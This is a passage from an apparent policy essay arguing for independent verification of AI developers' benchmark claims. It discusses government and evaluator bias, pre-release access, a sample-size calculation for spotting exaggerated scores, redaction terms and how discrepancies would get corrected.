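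The problem is easier to manage for benchmark scores than for judgements about risk. Several evaluators can run the same test, so an evaluator that favours a developer will stand out. A developer would also have less leverage if it had to give all qualified evaluators access on the same terms and couldn't withdraw that access because of a bad result.

Governments have their own biases. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as evidence that American AI dominates. His department also promotes American industry and restricts exports of advanced chips to China. An official tester in that position could choose benchmarks on which foreign models do badly, or work harder to get good results from domestic ones. Chinese developers have their own reasons to present the gap as small. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*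 reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models.

The best protection is for the tester to choose the benchmarks before seeing any results, use the same harness and effort rules for every model, and publish the individual answers where the questions aren't secret. An institute in another country can then repeat the test, and for DeepSeek anyone can, using the downloaded weights. The American scores are harder to check because OpenAI and Anthropic can change or withdraw their closed models. Members of the international network of AI institutes already agree on some testing methods, so they could divide these checks among themselves. This would reduce national bias but not remove it, because the network has no Chinese member.

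### What a fast verifier would need

To publish within days of a release, a verifier would need to arrange access before the developer chooses a launch date. It would need a standing right to test the final checkpoint about a week before release, through the same kind of connection that customers will use. After release, it could repeat part of the test through accounts that the developer can't trace to it, as Artificial Analysis does.

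The first check could be small. Suppose a developer reports 85% on a large benchmark and the true rate is 80%. A verifier that wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 395

questions, with one attempt at each. For a 10-point exaggeration, about 100 questions are enough. This treats the developer's score as exact and assumes a random choice of questions. It is suitable for tests with many short questions, but not for benchmarks as small as Terminal-Bench 4.0.

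The verifier should test each model twice, once in the developer's harness and once in a common one. It should also report refusals and answers from fallback models separately.

The verifier's contract would have to deny the developer any right to approve the result. The developer could have a day to point out factual errors and confidential details, after which the verifier would publish the result and list any redactions. METR and Transluce already have the right to disclose the effect of redactions. A benchmark score should need hardly any, since the number itself would never be confidential.

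An accurate score can still mislead, so the verifier should also describe what the model did. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Verifying a score on that benchmark would confirm that the changes passed the tests, but not that maintainers would accept them.

Finally, the verifier would need a way to get mistakes fixed. Governments could require developers, as a condition of the accord or of public contracts, to show the independent score beside their own and respond to any large discrepancy within a few days. The verifier could pass unresolved cases to a consumer-protection agency. A written notice would strengthen such a case, because a company that kept advertising the old figure could no longer say it hadn't known about the problem.
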